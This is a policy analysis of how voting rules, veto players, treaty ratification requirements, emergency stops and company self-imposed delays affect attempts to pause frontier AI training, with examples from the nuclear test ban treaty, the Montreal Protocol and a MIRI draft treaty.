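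Koh (2005), in *Optimal Sequential Decision Architectures and the Robustness of Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, derives the best procedure when each review takes time or money. After each review, the organisation counts the approvals so far. It accepts the project if the count is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the count is below a lower one, and otherwise orders another review. The gap between the thresholds narrows as reviews take more time or money. Requiring approval from every reviewer, or from just one, is best only in special cases. In the three-body example, a simple version of this procedure would be to adopt the pause as soon as two bodies had approved it, without waiting for the third.

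### When the bodies share their mistakes

These figures assume that the three bodies make mistakes independently, but two chambers that hear the same experts, or three governments that rely on the same laboratory's tests, will tend to be wrong together. To see how much this matters, suppose that with probability c all three bodies adopt the same judgement, which is as reliable as any single body's, and that otherwise they judge independently. The correlation between any two of their votes is then c.

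| Rule | Pause | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | Warranted | 0.512 | 0.541 | 0.656 |
| | Unwarranted | 0.027 | 0.054 | 0.164 |
| Two of three | Warranted | 0.896 | 0.886 | 0.848 |
| | Unwarranted | 0.216 | 0.224 | 0.258 |
| Any one suffices | Warranted | 0.992 | 0.973 | 0.896 |
| | Unwarranted | 0.657 | 0.621 | 0.479 |

Under unanimity, a correlation of only 0.1 doubles the rate of false alarms, because the rate is very low when the bodies err independently. A correlation of 0.5 multiplies it by six. But warranted pauses also pass more often, because the bodies disagree less. Under the two-of-three rule, correlation increases false alarms and makes warranted pauses less likely to pass. If c is 1, every rule passes warranted pauses with probability 0.8 and unwarranted ones with probability 0.3, so the second and third bodies only add delay.

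A designer who wants a second stage to add protection should give it its own evaluators before adding a third. This is hard for AI because few organisations can test a frontier model, and most of those depend on the developer for access.

### Approving because everyone else did

Requiring unanimity can also change how people vote. *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, considers a jury that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote affects the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. In that case the others have presumably seen signs of guilt, so even a juror whose own impression is that the defendant is innocent has a reason to vote guilty.

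The same thing happens with the three bodies if they consider both errors equally bad and start with even odds that the pause is warranted. A body's vote matters only if the other two approve. If those two vote on their own evidence, their approvals make the odds two to one in favour of the pause, even for a body whose own evidence is against it. That body then has a reason to approve. But if every body always approved, approvals would carry no information and this reason would disappear. In equilibrium, each body approves about 22% of the time when its own evidence is against the pause. An unwarranted pause then passes with probability 0.092, and a warranted one with probability 0.599, compared with 0.027 and 0.512 if every body followed its own evidence.

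Adding more bodies does not solve the problem. As their number grows, the rate of false alarms under unanimity approaches 17% and the rate of missed dangers approaches 39%. Under majority rule, both rates approach zero if mistakes are independent. Voting in sequence does not help much either. Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione showed in 2000 that such an equilibrium of a simultaneous vote remains an equilibrium when people vote one after another and can see earlier votes.

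Real legislatures are probably less subtle than this. Their members often want different things, and bodies that share their evidence before voting have less need to guess what the others know. But it is easy to imagine a milder version, in which the first chamber passes a doubtful bill because it expects the second to examine it, and the second passes the bill because the first has already approved it.

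### Veto players and the default

In the cases so far, the bodies all wanted the same result and differed only in their judgement. *Veto Players* (2002), by the political scientist George Tsebelis, covers bodies that want different results. It defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. A change is possible only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo. Adding a veto player can shrink the set of possible changes but can't enlarge it, and the set generally shrinks as the veto players' preferences move further apart.

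Suppose the strictness of AI training policy is scored from 0, meaning no restriction, to 10, meaning a complete ban. The House of Representatives prefers a 2, the Senate a 5 and the president a 9, and each accepts a change only if it brings policy closer to its own preference. If policy starts at 0, the House will accept anything up to 4, so nothing stricter than 4 can pass. If policy starts at 10, the president will refuse anything looser than 8. The same preferences can therefore produce a mild limit or a near-total ban, depending on where policy started.

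If policy starts between 2 and 9, legislation cannot change it, because any tightening moves it away from the House's preference and any loosening moves it away from the president's. This is a particular problem for a fixed FLOP threshold, which loosens over time without a vote. If Congress sets a limit with a strictness of 4, the House will block every correction until its strictness has fallen below 2.

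A fourth body that wanted a 6 would make no difference, since it would accept any change that the House and the president both accept. Tsebelis calls this absorption. Simply counting veto points can therefore exaggerate how hard it is to act, because several like-minded bodies block no more than one of them would. A single body with unusual preferences can still block a great deal.

Veto points therefore protect the default, and they guard against irreversible harm only if the default is the safer state. With training as the default, requiring all three bodies to agree to a pause gives a 49% chance of missing a real danger in the example. Suppose instead that every large run needs a licence, which three bodies must all agree to grant, and that each body approves a safe run with probability 0.8 and a dangerous one with probability 0.3. A dangerous run then gets a licence only 2.7% of the time,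 but 49% of safe runs do not get one either. People who want many checks on a decision about AI should first ask whether training can continue during those checks.

Countries license training runs in parallel, so a run needs only one country's approval. A developer that one government turns down may be able to move the run elsewhere, or a rival abroad may do something similar. If three countries license runs independently and each wrongly approves a given dangerous run 30% of the time, at least one approves it 66% of the time. A treaty that required every member's consent for a large run would put those reviews in series, so any member could block it. But the parallel arrangement stays in place until the treaty has passed its own sequence of approvals.

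### Two votes by the same electorate

One way to add a stage without creating another body is to have the same people vote twice. In the 2019 working paper that preceded their article on Brexit, Moldovanu and Rosar analyse a rule under which a country leaves only if a majority votes to leave in two consecutive periods. The first majority only puts leaving on the ballot in the next period. If the second vote fails, the process starts again.

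Staged ratification prevents the hasty exits that can happen under an ordinary majority rule. The first vote cannot take the country out, so it offers today's winners no immediate gain, and in the model they do not know whether they will still be winners at the second vote. Everyone therefore judges the first vote by its effect on the future. If staying for ever is better on average and people care enough about the future, they all vote against taking exit to a second vote. In the example where an average of 43% of people win from leaving, this works whenever d, the weight people put on the next period, is above 0.875. It also works with any majority threshold, so nobody has to calculate the right one.

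When leaving is sometimes right, the disadvantage of a second vote is delay. In the uniform example, any share of winners is equally likely. With simple majorities, everyone votes to open the question, and each second vote has an even chance of passing. The country leaves after four periods on average, compared with two under a single simple majority. With d at 0.9, the two-vote rule is worth about 0.19 more than staying for ever, which is worse than a single simple majority at about 0.23 more and the planner's policy at about 0.29 more. Moldovanu and Rosar find that two simple majorities often work better than two supermajorities, because a higher threshold makes a long delay more likely.

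The economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed a stricter version for Brexit just after the referendum. It would have required two popular votes at least two years apart, followed by a 60% vote in the House of Commons.

For AI, two consecutive votes suit a decision to lift a pause better than a decision to impose one. If a legislature has to vote twice, a year apart, before allowing a large training run, the pause protects everyone in the meantime, whereas requiring two votes before a pause begins gives developers a year to finish the runs in question, unless an interim stop applies. The interval also has to produce new evidence, or voters will mostly repeat their mistakes and the correlation between errors in the two votes will be near 1.

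### Legislatures, treaties and protocols

In the United States, a bill to pause training needs a majority in the House, a majority in the Senate and the president's signature. In practice, most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and if the president vetoes the bill, two thirds of each chamber must vote to override the veto. Committees can also block a bill, because one that stays in committee never gets a vote. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is now in committee. If it became law, the ban would become the default, and anyone who wanted to repeal it would have to go through the same steps.

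Treaties are harder to approve. The president signs a treaty, but can ratify it only after two thirds of the senators present consent, so 34 senators can block it when all 100 are present. A treaty that restricted private companies would probably also need an implementing law, which the House could block.

States often make international agreements in two steps. As Villalobos and Maas describe in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, states first accept loosely specified obligations in a framework convention and then fill in the details in later protocols. The best-known success is the protection of the ozone layer. States agreed on the Vienna Convention in 1985 without binding cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, and added the cuts in the Montreal Protocol two years later. The approach worked less well for climate change. The framework convention dates from 1992, but its Kyoto Protocol did not enter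 into force until 2005, and the United States never ratified it.

A framework convention is attractive because a government can join before it knows what limits it would accept. This is also its weakness, because joining leaves the default almost unchanged and each state can decline the later protocols that would set limits. Villalobos and Maas think a framework convention may be the most workable treaty for AI, but warn that it could be as ineffective as many earlier ones. They recommend a hybrid with a wide scope and specific obligations from the start on issues where states already agree. For training runs, those obligations might include reporting large clusters of chips. A pause would probably have to wait for a protocol, and the delay matters more than it did for ozone if training methods change substantially in the meantime.

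### The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the clearest example of a ratification rule that blocked a ban. States finished negotiating it in 1996, and it is still not in force. Kimball writes in *Learning From the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that American and Soviet leaders had tried to negotiate a complete ban in 1958–59 and again in 1963, but could not agree on inspections. They settled for a partial treaty, and hundreds more tests followed underground.

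Negotiations on the full ban began in 1994 in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. Acronym's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) gives a detailed account. For the first two years hardly anyone paid attention to the rule for entry into force, because most diplomats assumed it would be easy to settle at the end. The proposals took three forms: a set number of ratifications, such as the 65 that the Chemical Weapons Convention required; a list of states that all had to ratify; or a list with a waiver that would let the states that had ratified go ahead without the rest after a certain date.

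Russia, Britain, China, Pakistan and Egypt insisted that every state capable of testing had to join before the treaty took effect. In practice this meant the five declared nuclear powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan. The motive was reasonable, because no government wants to give up testing while a rival continues. But India refused to be pressured in this way, so the drafters looked for neutral-sounding lists that included all eight. One British proposal named 37 countries that would host important monitoring facilities. India responded by withdrawing its facilities from the network.

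On 20 June 1996 the chairman of the talks, Jaap Ramaker, suggested a compromise. The listed states would have five years to ratify. After that, the treaty would enter into force automatically once it had 75 ratifications, unless a ratifying state asked for a conference, which could then bring it into force by a two-thirds majority. A ratifying state that disagreed could postpone its own membership until the original condition was met. Acronym judges the scheme ingenious and potentially workable, but it was complicated and came late, and Russia and Britain rejected it. Since 179 states have now ratified the treaty, it would very probably be in force today under Ramaker's rule, though not for states that had stayed out.

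The final text names 44 states instead. They are the members of the Conference that took part in its 1996 session and had nuclear power or research reactors, according to lists from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The treaty takes effect 180 days after the last of the 44 ratifies. India objected, and the talks ended on 9 August without a consensus. As IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts, supporters then took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September 1996. India could not veto the text there, but it can still keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it, as can any of the other 43 states.

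A treaty that takes effect only after a long list of states has ratified it may fail even when almost all of them are willing. If each of 44 states had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would ratify would be 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10%. At 99% each, it would still be only 64%.

The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the first day it was open for signature. The Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, with 67 votes in favour needed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing*. The treaty would also have failed under a simple majority, so the two-thirds rule did not decide that vote, but the rule probably had more effect later. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification at once, then let it drop for lack of votes, according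 to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Joe Biden also supported the treaty but never asked the Senate to reconsider it.

Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, explains that Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023 to put itself on the same footing as the United States. So one state's refusal can lead to another's.

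In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the nuclear test ban treaty, according to Persico's *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle* (2026). Tonga is not on the list of states that must ratify before the treaty takes effect, so its ratification did not bring that closer. Each listed state can use its position as leverage in other disputes. Mehr News' *Iran slams silence towards US attacks on its nuclear sites* reports that Iran's representative told the treaty's preparatory commission that American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites could further delay entry into force.

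The treaty offers almost no way around this requirement. Its text, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), allows amendments only after entry into force, so states cannot use an amendment to shorten the list of countries that must ratify first. States that have ratified can hold conferences on speeding up ratification, but these decide by consensus and cannot waive the requirement. Some delegates dismissed them in advance as handwringing conferences. Ninety-two states attended the first in October 1999, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CTBT Article XIV Conferences*, and the most recent was in 2025.

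Other veto points in the same treaty would protect the ban if it ever took effect. China wanted to keep the option of nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. Under the final text, a review conference would first have to agree by consensus that such explosions might be allowed, and an amendment conference would then have to adopt the change with no votes against. Acronym points out that this procedure is stricter than for any other amendment, and considers the chance of such a change remote. China could accept it because the option still existed on paper. One listed state can therefore keep testing legal under the treaty by refusing to ratify, but once the treaty is in force, any member could block an exception even for peaceful explosions.

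Even so, nuclear testing has almost stopped. There have been more than 2,000 tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, The Korea Times reports, and only North Korea has tested this century, most recently in September 2017. More than 90% of the 337 planned monitoring facilities are running, including Russia's. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing, but it had not done so by late September 2026. The gap is in enforcement, because the executive council that would approve on-site inspections will not exist until the treaty is in force.

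It is hard to say how much of the restraint comes from the treaty. The main nuclear powers had already tested many times and could maintain their weapons partly through experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, so they lost relatively little by giving up tests. An AI company that gave up its next training run would lose its next product, and seismic stations cannot detect a training run as they can a nuclear test. An unratified AI treaty would probably have less effect than this one has had.

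A treaty to pause training would face the same dilemma over entry into force, because the pause would achieve little without the United States and China, and each would want a guarantee that the other was bound. If the treaty required ratification by only those two, two states could block it instead of 44. The Montreal Protocol instead needed ratifications from at least 11 states that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the relevant chemicals. An AI treaty might similarly require ratification by states that together hold 80% of the world's AI chips. No small country could then block it alone, but any country with more than a fifth of the chips still could, so a fallback like Ramaker's would be useful under this rule too.

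## Stopping quickly and changing limits between votes

A training run can finish before a legislature holds its first hearing about it. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 Nvidia H100s, chips commonly used to train AI, would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations at half their peak speed. At the same speed per chip, a data centre with 100,000 of them would need less than three hours, and would reach 10²⁶ in about 12 days. The Montreal Protocol, which was quick for a treaty, took more than 15 months to enter into force. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

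There are three main remedies. An official can order an emergency stop that lapses unless a larger body confirms it. Governments can apply a treaty provisionally, before ratifying it. Or the law can let a smaller body adjust a limit without a new round of ratification.

### Emergency stops that lapse unless confirmed

Stopping a training run mainly causes delay. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and can resume from the latest one. A mistaken short stop therefore does fairly little harm, and an official can reasonably order one on weaker evidence than a permanent ban would need.

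To see how much weaker, take the invented units used earlier, in which a safe run brings a benefit of 100 and a dangerous one does harm of 200. An official who had to stop the run for good or not at all should stop it only if the chance of danger was above one third. Now suppose she can stop it for a month, losing 1 unit of benefit, and that two bodies, as reliable as those in the ratification example, must then both agree to make the stop permanent. If the run is dangerous, they confirm the stop 64% of the time, which prevents an expected harm of 0.64 × 200 = 128. If the run is safe, they wrongly confirm the stop 9% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.09 × 100 + 0.91 × 1, or about 10. The official should then order the one-month stop whenever the chance of danger is above about 7%.

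Nearly all of that loss of 10 comes from the wrongful confirmations rather than the month's delay. The benefit also depends on the confirming bodies, because if they would never confirm a stop, the dangerous run would resume a month later unless somebody had fixed it in the meantime. So the stop has to last long enough for them to meet and look at the evidence.

The default when legislators do nothing matters even more. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations immediately, but these lapse seven days after ministers put them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. They lapse after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. Under the American National Emergencies Act, by contrast, a president can renew an emergency every year without a vote, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in each chamber to end one against the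 president's wishes. In 2019 Congress voted to end Donald Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto. Presidents have renewed Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades.

The obvious abuse is to reissue the same order each time it lapses. Requiring new evidence for a second order would help, though somebody would have to judge what counts as new. An official could also stop one company but not its competitor, or threaten a stop to gain an advantage in an unrelated dispute. Amodei wants governments to be able to block dangerous training, but through a defined administrative process that rules out arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment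 is so poor, but still prefers a government's judgement to that of a company assessing its own product.

An emergency power is also useless if its holder doesn't want to use it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, includes an emergency shutdown power. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, an under secretary of commerce would enforce the act, and the states would permanently lose the power to step in if that official did nothing. A first stop may not require new legislation. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down with little preparation, and the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 is some evidence for that.

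### Applying a treaty before ratification

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states agree to apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force. The governments that sign can usually do this without their legislatures. This early application ends for a state when the treaty enters into force or when that state gives notice that it does not intend to join.

Provisional application of a treaty can start very quickly. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, it agreed to apply the treaty at once instead of waiting the usual 30 days, and inspectors were in Damascus by 1 October. Provisional application can also last much longer than planned. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade treaty, provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

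Legislatures have reason to dislike provisional application, because it lets a government take on very large obligations that its parliament has never approved. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and applied it provisionally, but its parliament never ratified it. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague still ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion for breaking the treaty in its treatment of the oil company Yukos.

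In the United States the limits are tighter. A president can apply a treaty provisionally only with powers that the Constitution or existing laws already give, and banning private training runs might well need a new law. The government could probably share information about data centres with China, or admit inspectors to federal facilities. It could also stop private runs, but only if the AI Futures Project is right about the powers the government already has.

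Provisional application would still suit some parts of a training treaty. The draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives states 120 days after entry into force to find their larger clusters of chips and move them into monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues think that governments could locate the largest data centres within days or weeks. Two governments with the necessary powers could therefore stop the largest training runs on the day they signed, and add the smaller clusters later. Until inspections began, each would have to rely on its own intelligence services to check that the other had stopped. One of them might sign, let the other stop, train in secret, and then announce that it will not ratify.

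### Who can change what in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft has unusually detailed rules for changing a limit between votes. The states that join form a coalition with an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council's first members are the United States and China. It can admit others, although MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says the Council may always consist of those two. The Council sets policy and the budget, approves short-notice inspections, and appoints a Director-General to run the Technical Body for a four-year term, renewable once. It acts only by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Each member can also veto the Technical Body's decisions.

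The draft bans all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It also bans more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on any model that predates the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these have published weights, so the treaty could not stop people from using them, but it could stop large improvements. A developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP has to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation beforehand, and may use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below that threshold, which is about what 16 H100s can do in a week, need no permission.

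| Decision | Who makes it | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary change to a threshold | The Technical Body, unless a Council member vetoes it | The old threshold stays |
| Emergency change to a threshold | The Director-General alone, for 30 days | The change lapses after 30 days |
| Approval of a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site, in writing | The run cannot start |
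| Pause of a monitored run | The Technical Body, if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour | Either member can apparently veto the pause |
| Exemption for a safe use, such as medicine or self-driving cars | The Technical Body, unless a Council member vetoes it | There is no exemption |
| Amendment of the treaty | The Council, by consensus | The text stays as it is |

The Director-General can use the emergency power only if doing nothing would pose a security risk. The power also covers changes to the size of the chip clusters that inspectors monitor and to the boundary between permitted and forbidden research. An emergency change lapses unless both members approve it within thirty days, which is a short time for two rival governments to agree. An ordinary change stands unless someone vetoes it, so a Director-General who expected one member to stay silent might do better to use the ordinary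 procedure.

The relevant article does not forbid the Director-General from repeating an emergency change after it lapses. The Council can dismiss a Director-General who does this, but it decides by consensus, so one satisfied member could block the dismissal. The other member can protect itself with its veto, but the draft does not make clear whether the veto works during the first 30 days. Anyone adapting this text should clarify that.

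The veto over pauses seems a more serious flaw. Read literally, the draft would let China cancel a pause order against a Chinese company's training run and the United States cancel one against an American company's. Each country would be most tempted to use its veto in those cases. It would be safer if a pause order stood until both members agreed to lift it.

### How a fixed limit loosens

Scher and colleagues see the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, and it would probably work that way. But a single member can block a tightening just as easily, and a limit on computation needs regular tightening to remain equally restrictive.

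Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would, after three years, produce a model as capable as one that needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. To keep the limit equally strict, the Technical Body would have to lower it from 10²⁴ to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP over those three years. The draft's ban on research into more powerful training methods should slow this progress, but Scher and colleagues expect that some may continue. Progress may also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven.

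Like the House in the earlier example, a Council member that prefers a looser limit can block corrections. If it would be content with a limit ten times looser than the original, it will block them for about 25 months at this rate. This can happen without either government cheating or changing its mind.

A review conference meets after three years and every three years after that. All parties can attend, but the conference cannot change the limits, and the Council does not have to adopt the parties' recommendations. Scher and colleagues take the model from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has a review conference every five years and has never been amended. They concede that three years may be too long for AI.

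*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several other proposals that would revise the limit more often. One calls for a meeting in Geneva at least once a year, and another suggests that regulators revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. If methods improve threefold each year, a limit loosens by a factor of three between yearly revisions but by only a fifth between revisions two months apart. But more frequent meetings do not help if the same member vetoes the change each time.

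A schedule in the treaty would help more. The limit could fall by a factor of three every year unless the Council agreed to hold it, so neither member could stop the tightening alone. But if the ban on research succeeded and methods stopped improving, the limit would keep falling for no good reason, and either member could block any relief.

### Safety institutes as the trigger

Scholefield and colleagues avoid the veto by giving the decision to experts. Under their proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty, AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise a training threshold in FLOP. The institutes could add other measures if computation proved a poor guide to risk. Developers could still train models above the threshold, but they would have to let the institutes examine those models and their internal workings repeatedly during development. If the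 institutes found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that development paused. Some rival proposals let an international laboratory train models above the limit, but this treaty has no such exemption.

The treaty would need the United States and China as members. Once it was in force, a pause would need no further vote, so the treaty could in principle stop a training run within days of a worrying test result. Its weak point is the test itself, since Scholefield and colleagues admit that evaluation is an immature science and that small changes in how testers phrase a question can change the results significantly. They also describe researcher Luca Righetti's objection that a model that fails a test of some dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer exam questions about biology and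 still be no help to a novice who wants to make a weapon.

Many test results will therefore be inconclusive, and the proposal is ambiguous about what should happen then. The institutes are supposed to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which suggests that a training run should stop if they are in doubt, but states are required to act only if the institutes determine that there is such a risk, which suggests that the run continues. A drafter would have to choose between these rules, and stopping when in doubt makes sense if a pause is easy to lift.

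The recommendations also leave open how many institutes must agree. An institute may get full access only to models from its own country, so Scholefield and colleagues expect the institutes would have to recognise each other's results. In practice, the American institute would judge American models and a Chinese one would judge Chinese models. When they wrote, China had no official institute, though five organisations did similar work between them. The likely abuse is that a government presses its institute to pass a national champion's models. Letting any recognised institute order a short pause would reduce this risk but produce more false alarms, and a government could then use its institute to harass foreign rivals.

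### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten or otherwise adjust the timetable for cutting any chemical the treaty already covers, without any parliament having to ratify the change. They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after they receive formal notice.

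In 1987 the members had agreed only to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, by the end of the century. In London in June 1990 they adjusted the timetable to eliminate these chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries to 1996. Adjusting the timetable was faster than amending the treaty. The London adjustments took effect in March 1991. An amendment from the same meeting, which added new chemicals, needed ratification and took effect only in August 1992, and only for the states that had ratified it.

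If 20 governments each recognise a warranted change 80% of the time, independently of one another, all 20 would approve it only about 1% of the time, but at least 14, enough for a two-thirds majority, would approve it 91% of the time. If each wrongly approves an unwarranted change 30% of the time, a two-thirds majority would approve it in fewer than one case in 3,000. Real governments share evidence and have interests of their own, so these figures overstate how well the two-thirds rule would work. The Protocol's members have settled their adjustments by consensus, but a state that knows it can be outvoted has more reason to compromise.

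The power is narrow, which limits its abuse. A majority can change the numbers for chemicals already on the list but cannot add new ones. An AI treaty could similarly let a majority lower the FLOP threshold but require ratification for new kinds of restriction. But a new training method might make computation a poor measure of danger, and the quick procedure would then not apply.

National law also has to give effect to international decisions. The American Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its timetable when the Protocol's members speed up theirs. Without such a provision, American courts might not enforce what the members decide. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that the members' decision on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide was not binding law in the United States.

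The timing would also need to change. Members must receive a proposed adjustment six months before the meeting, so the process takes about a year, during which an AI limit might loosen threefold. The stakes are also higher for whoever loses the vote. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares the CFC market, worth about $10 billion when states made the Protocol, with Nvidia's shares, worth $4 trillion. This is somewhat unfair, because it compares the size of a market with the value of a company's shares, but the gap is enormous. The United States and China would probably refuse to join unless they could block adjustments, which would bring back the veto.

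### Stops that companies impose on themselves

Companies can act faster than any of these bodies. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. That month, OpenAI halted the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

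On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to protect its weights better and to improve the model's alignment with human values, and it moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

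Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, uses the group's model to estimate that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, but thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is much shorter than the delay because only pretraining stops. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods, with help from the company's existing models, and the postponed run will benefit from whatever they find.

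A shorter wait has more effect if it applies to every model. Anthropic will also, as an experiment, wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if this continued for as long as AI was speeding up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen considerably. Lifland estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five.

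Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They also use the AI Futures Project's model, so the two sets of estimates would share any error in it. They say the waits do not cause longer delays because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) likens Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 km/h.

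These estimates are a poor measure of what the six weeks are for. A chief executive can stop a run on suspicion, without proving anything to a court or a rival government, and use the time for a specific task such as securing the weights. If Anthropic finishes that task, the delay may be more valuable than the three-day figure implies, since nobody can recall stolen weights. The decision is also easier to make because the same person can reverse it.

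But a company cannot stop its competitors. Mathur reports that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If Anthropic delayed for much longer than that, it could lose its position without making anyone else stop. Amodei rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Employees of the leading AI companies called in an open letter for the ability to slow development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi argued that this would require companies, and eventually governments, to cooperate, and that they would have to prepare for it in advance.

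A chief executive also cannot give outsiders much assurance that the stop will last. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and its new shareholders may want the next model soon. No outside body has to agree before pretraining starts.

A government that can reverse its own pause has more bargaining power. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing its lead. The threat to resume is credible because no treaty or foreign government would prevent it.

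The same freedom makes such a stop an unreliable long-term limit. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and let the commerce secretary revise that figure. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

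## Setting how a pause ends

A pause can end in four ways. It can expire on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. It can end when a stated condition is met, such as a scientific finding. It can continue until a legislature or the members of a treaty vote to lift it. Or it can start at once and end under conditions that someone specifies later.

Treaties offer few models for stating the condition that ends a pause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at how arms control and environmental treaties end, from the 1922 limits on warships to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found that none sets specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly cover what happens when one member wants to leave.

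### When nobody can agree

Suppose a pause expires every two years unless the legislature renews it, and each renewal has a 0.8 chance of passing. The chance that the pause survives five renewal votes is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If the pause instead continues until the legislature repeals it, with a 0.1 chance of repeal in each two-year period, its chance of surviving five periods is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

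The same legislature could produce both figures. In each period, it might have an 80% chance of being able to pass a vote to continue the pause, a 10% chance of being able to pass a vote to end it, and a 10% chance of deadlock, in which it can pass neither. The default matters only in a deadlock, so it matters more when deadlock is more common.

| Can pass a vote to continue | Can pass a vote to end | Deadlock | Survives five periods if it expires unless renewed | Survives five periods if it continues unless repealed |
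|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 33% | 59% |
| 60% | 10% | 30% | 8% | 59% |
| 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.2% | 59% |

In the last row, a pause that needs renewal almost certainly lapses, even though the legislature is three times as likely to have the votes to keep it as to end it. The US Congress is often closer to that row than to the first because a bill must clear so many veto points.

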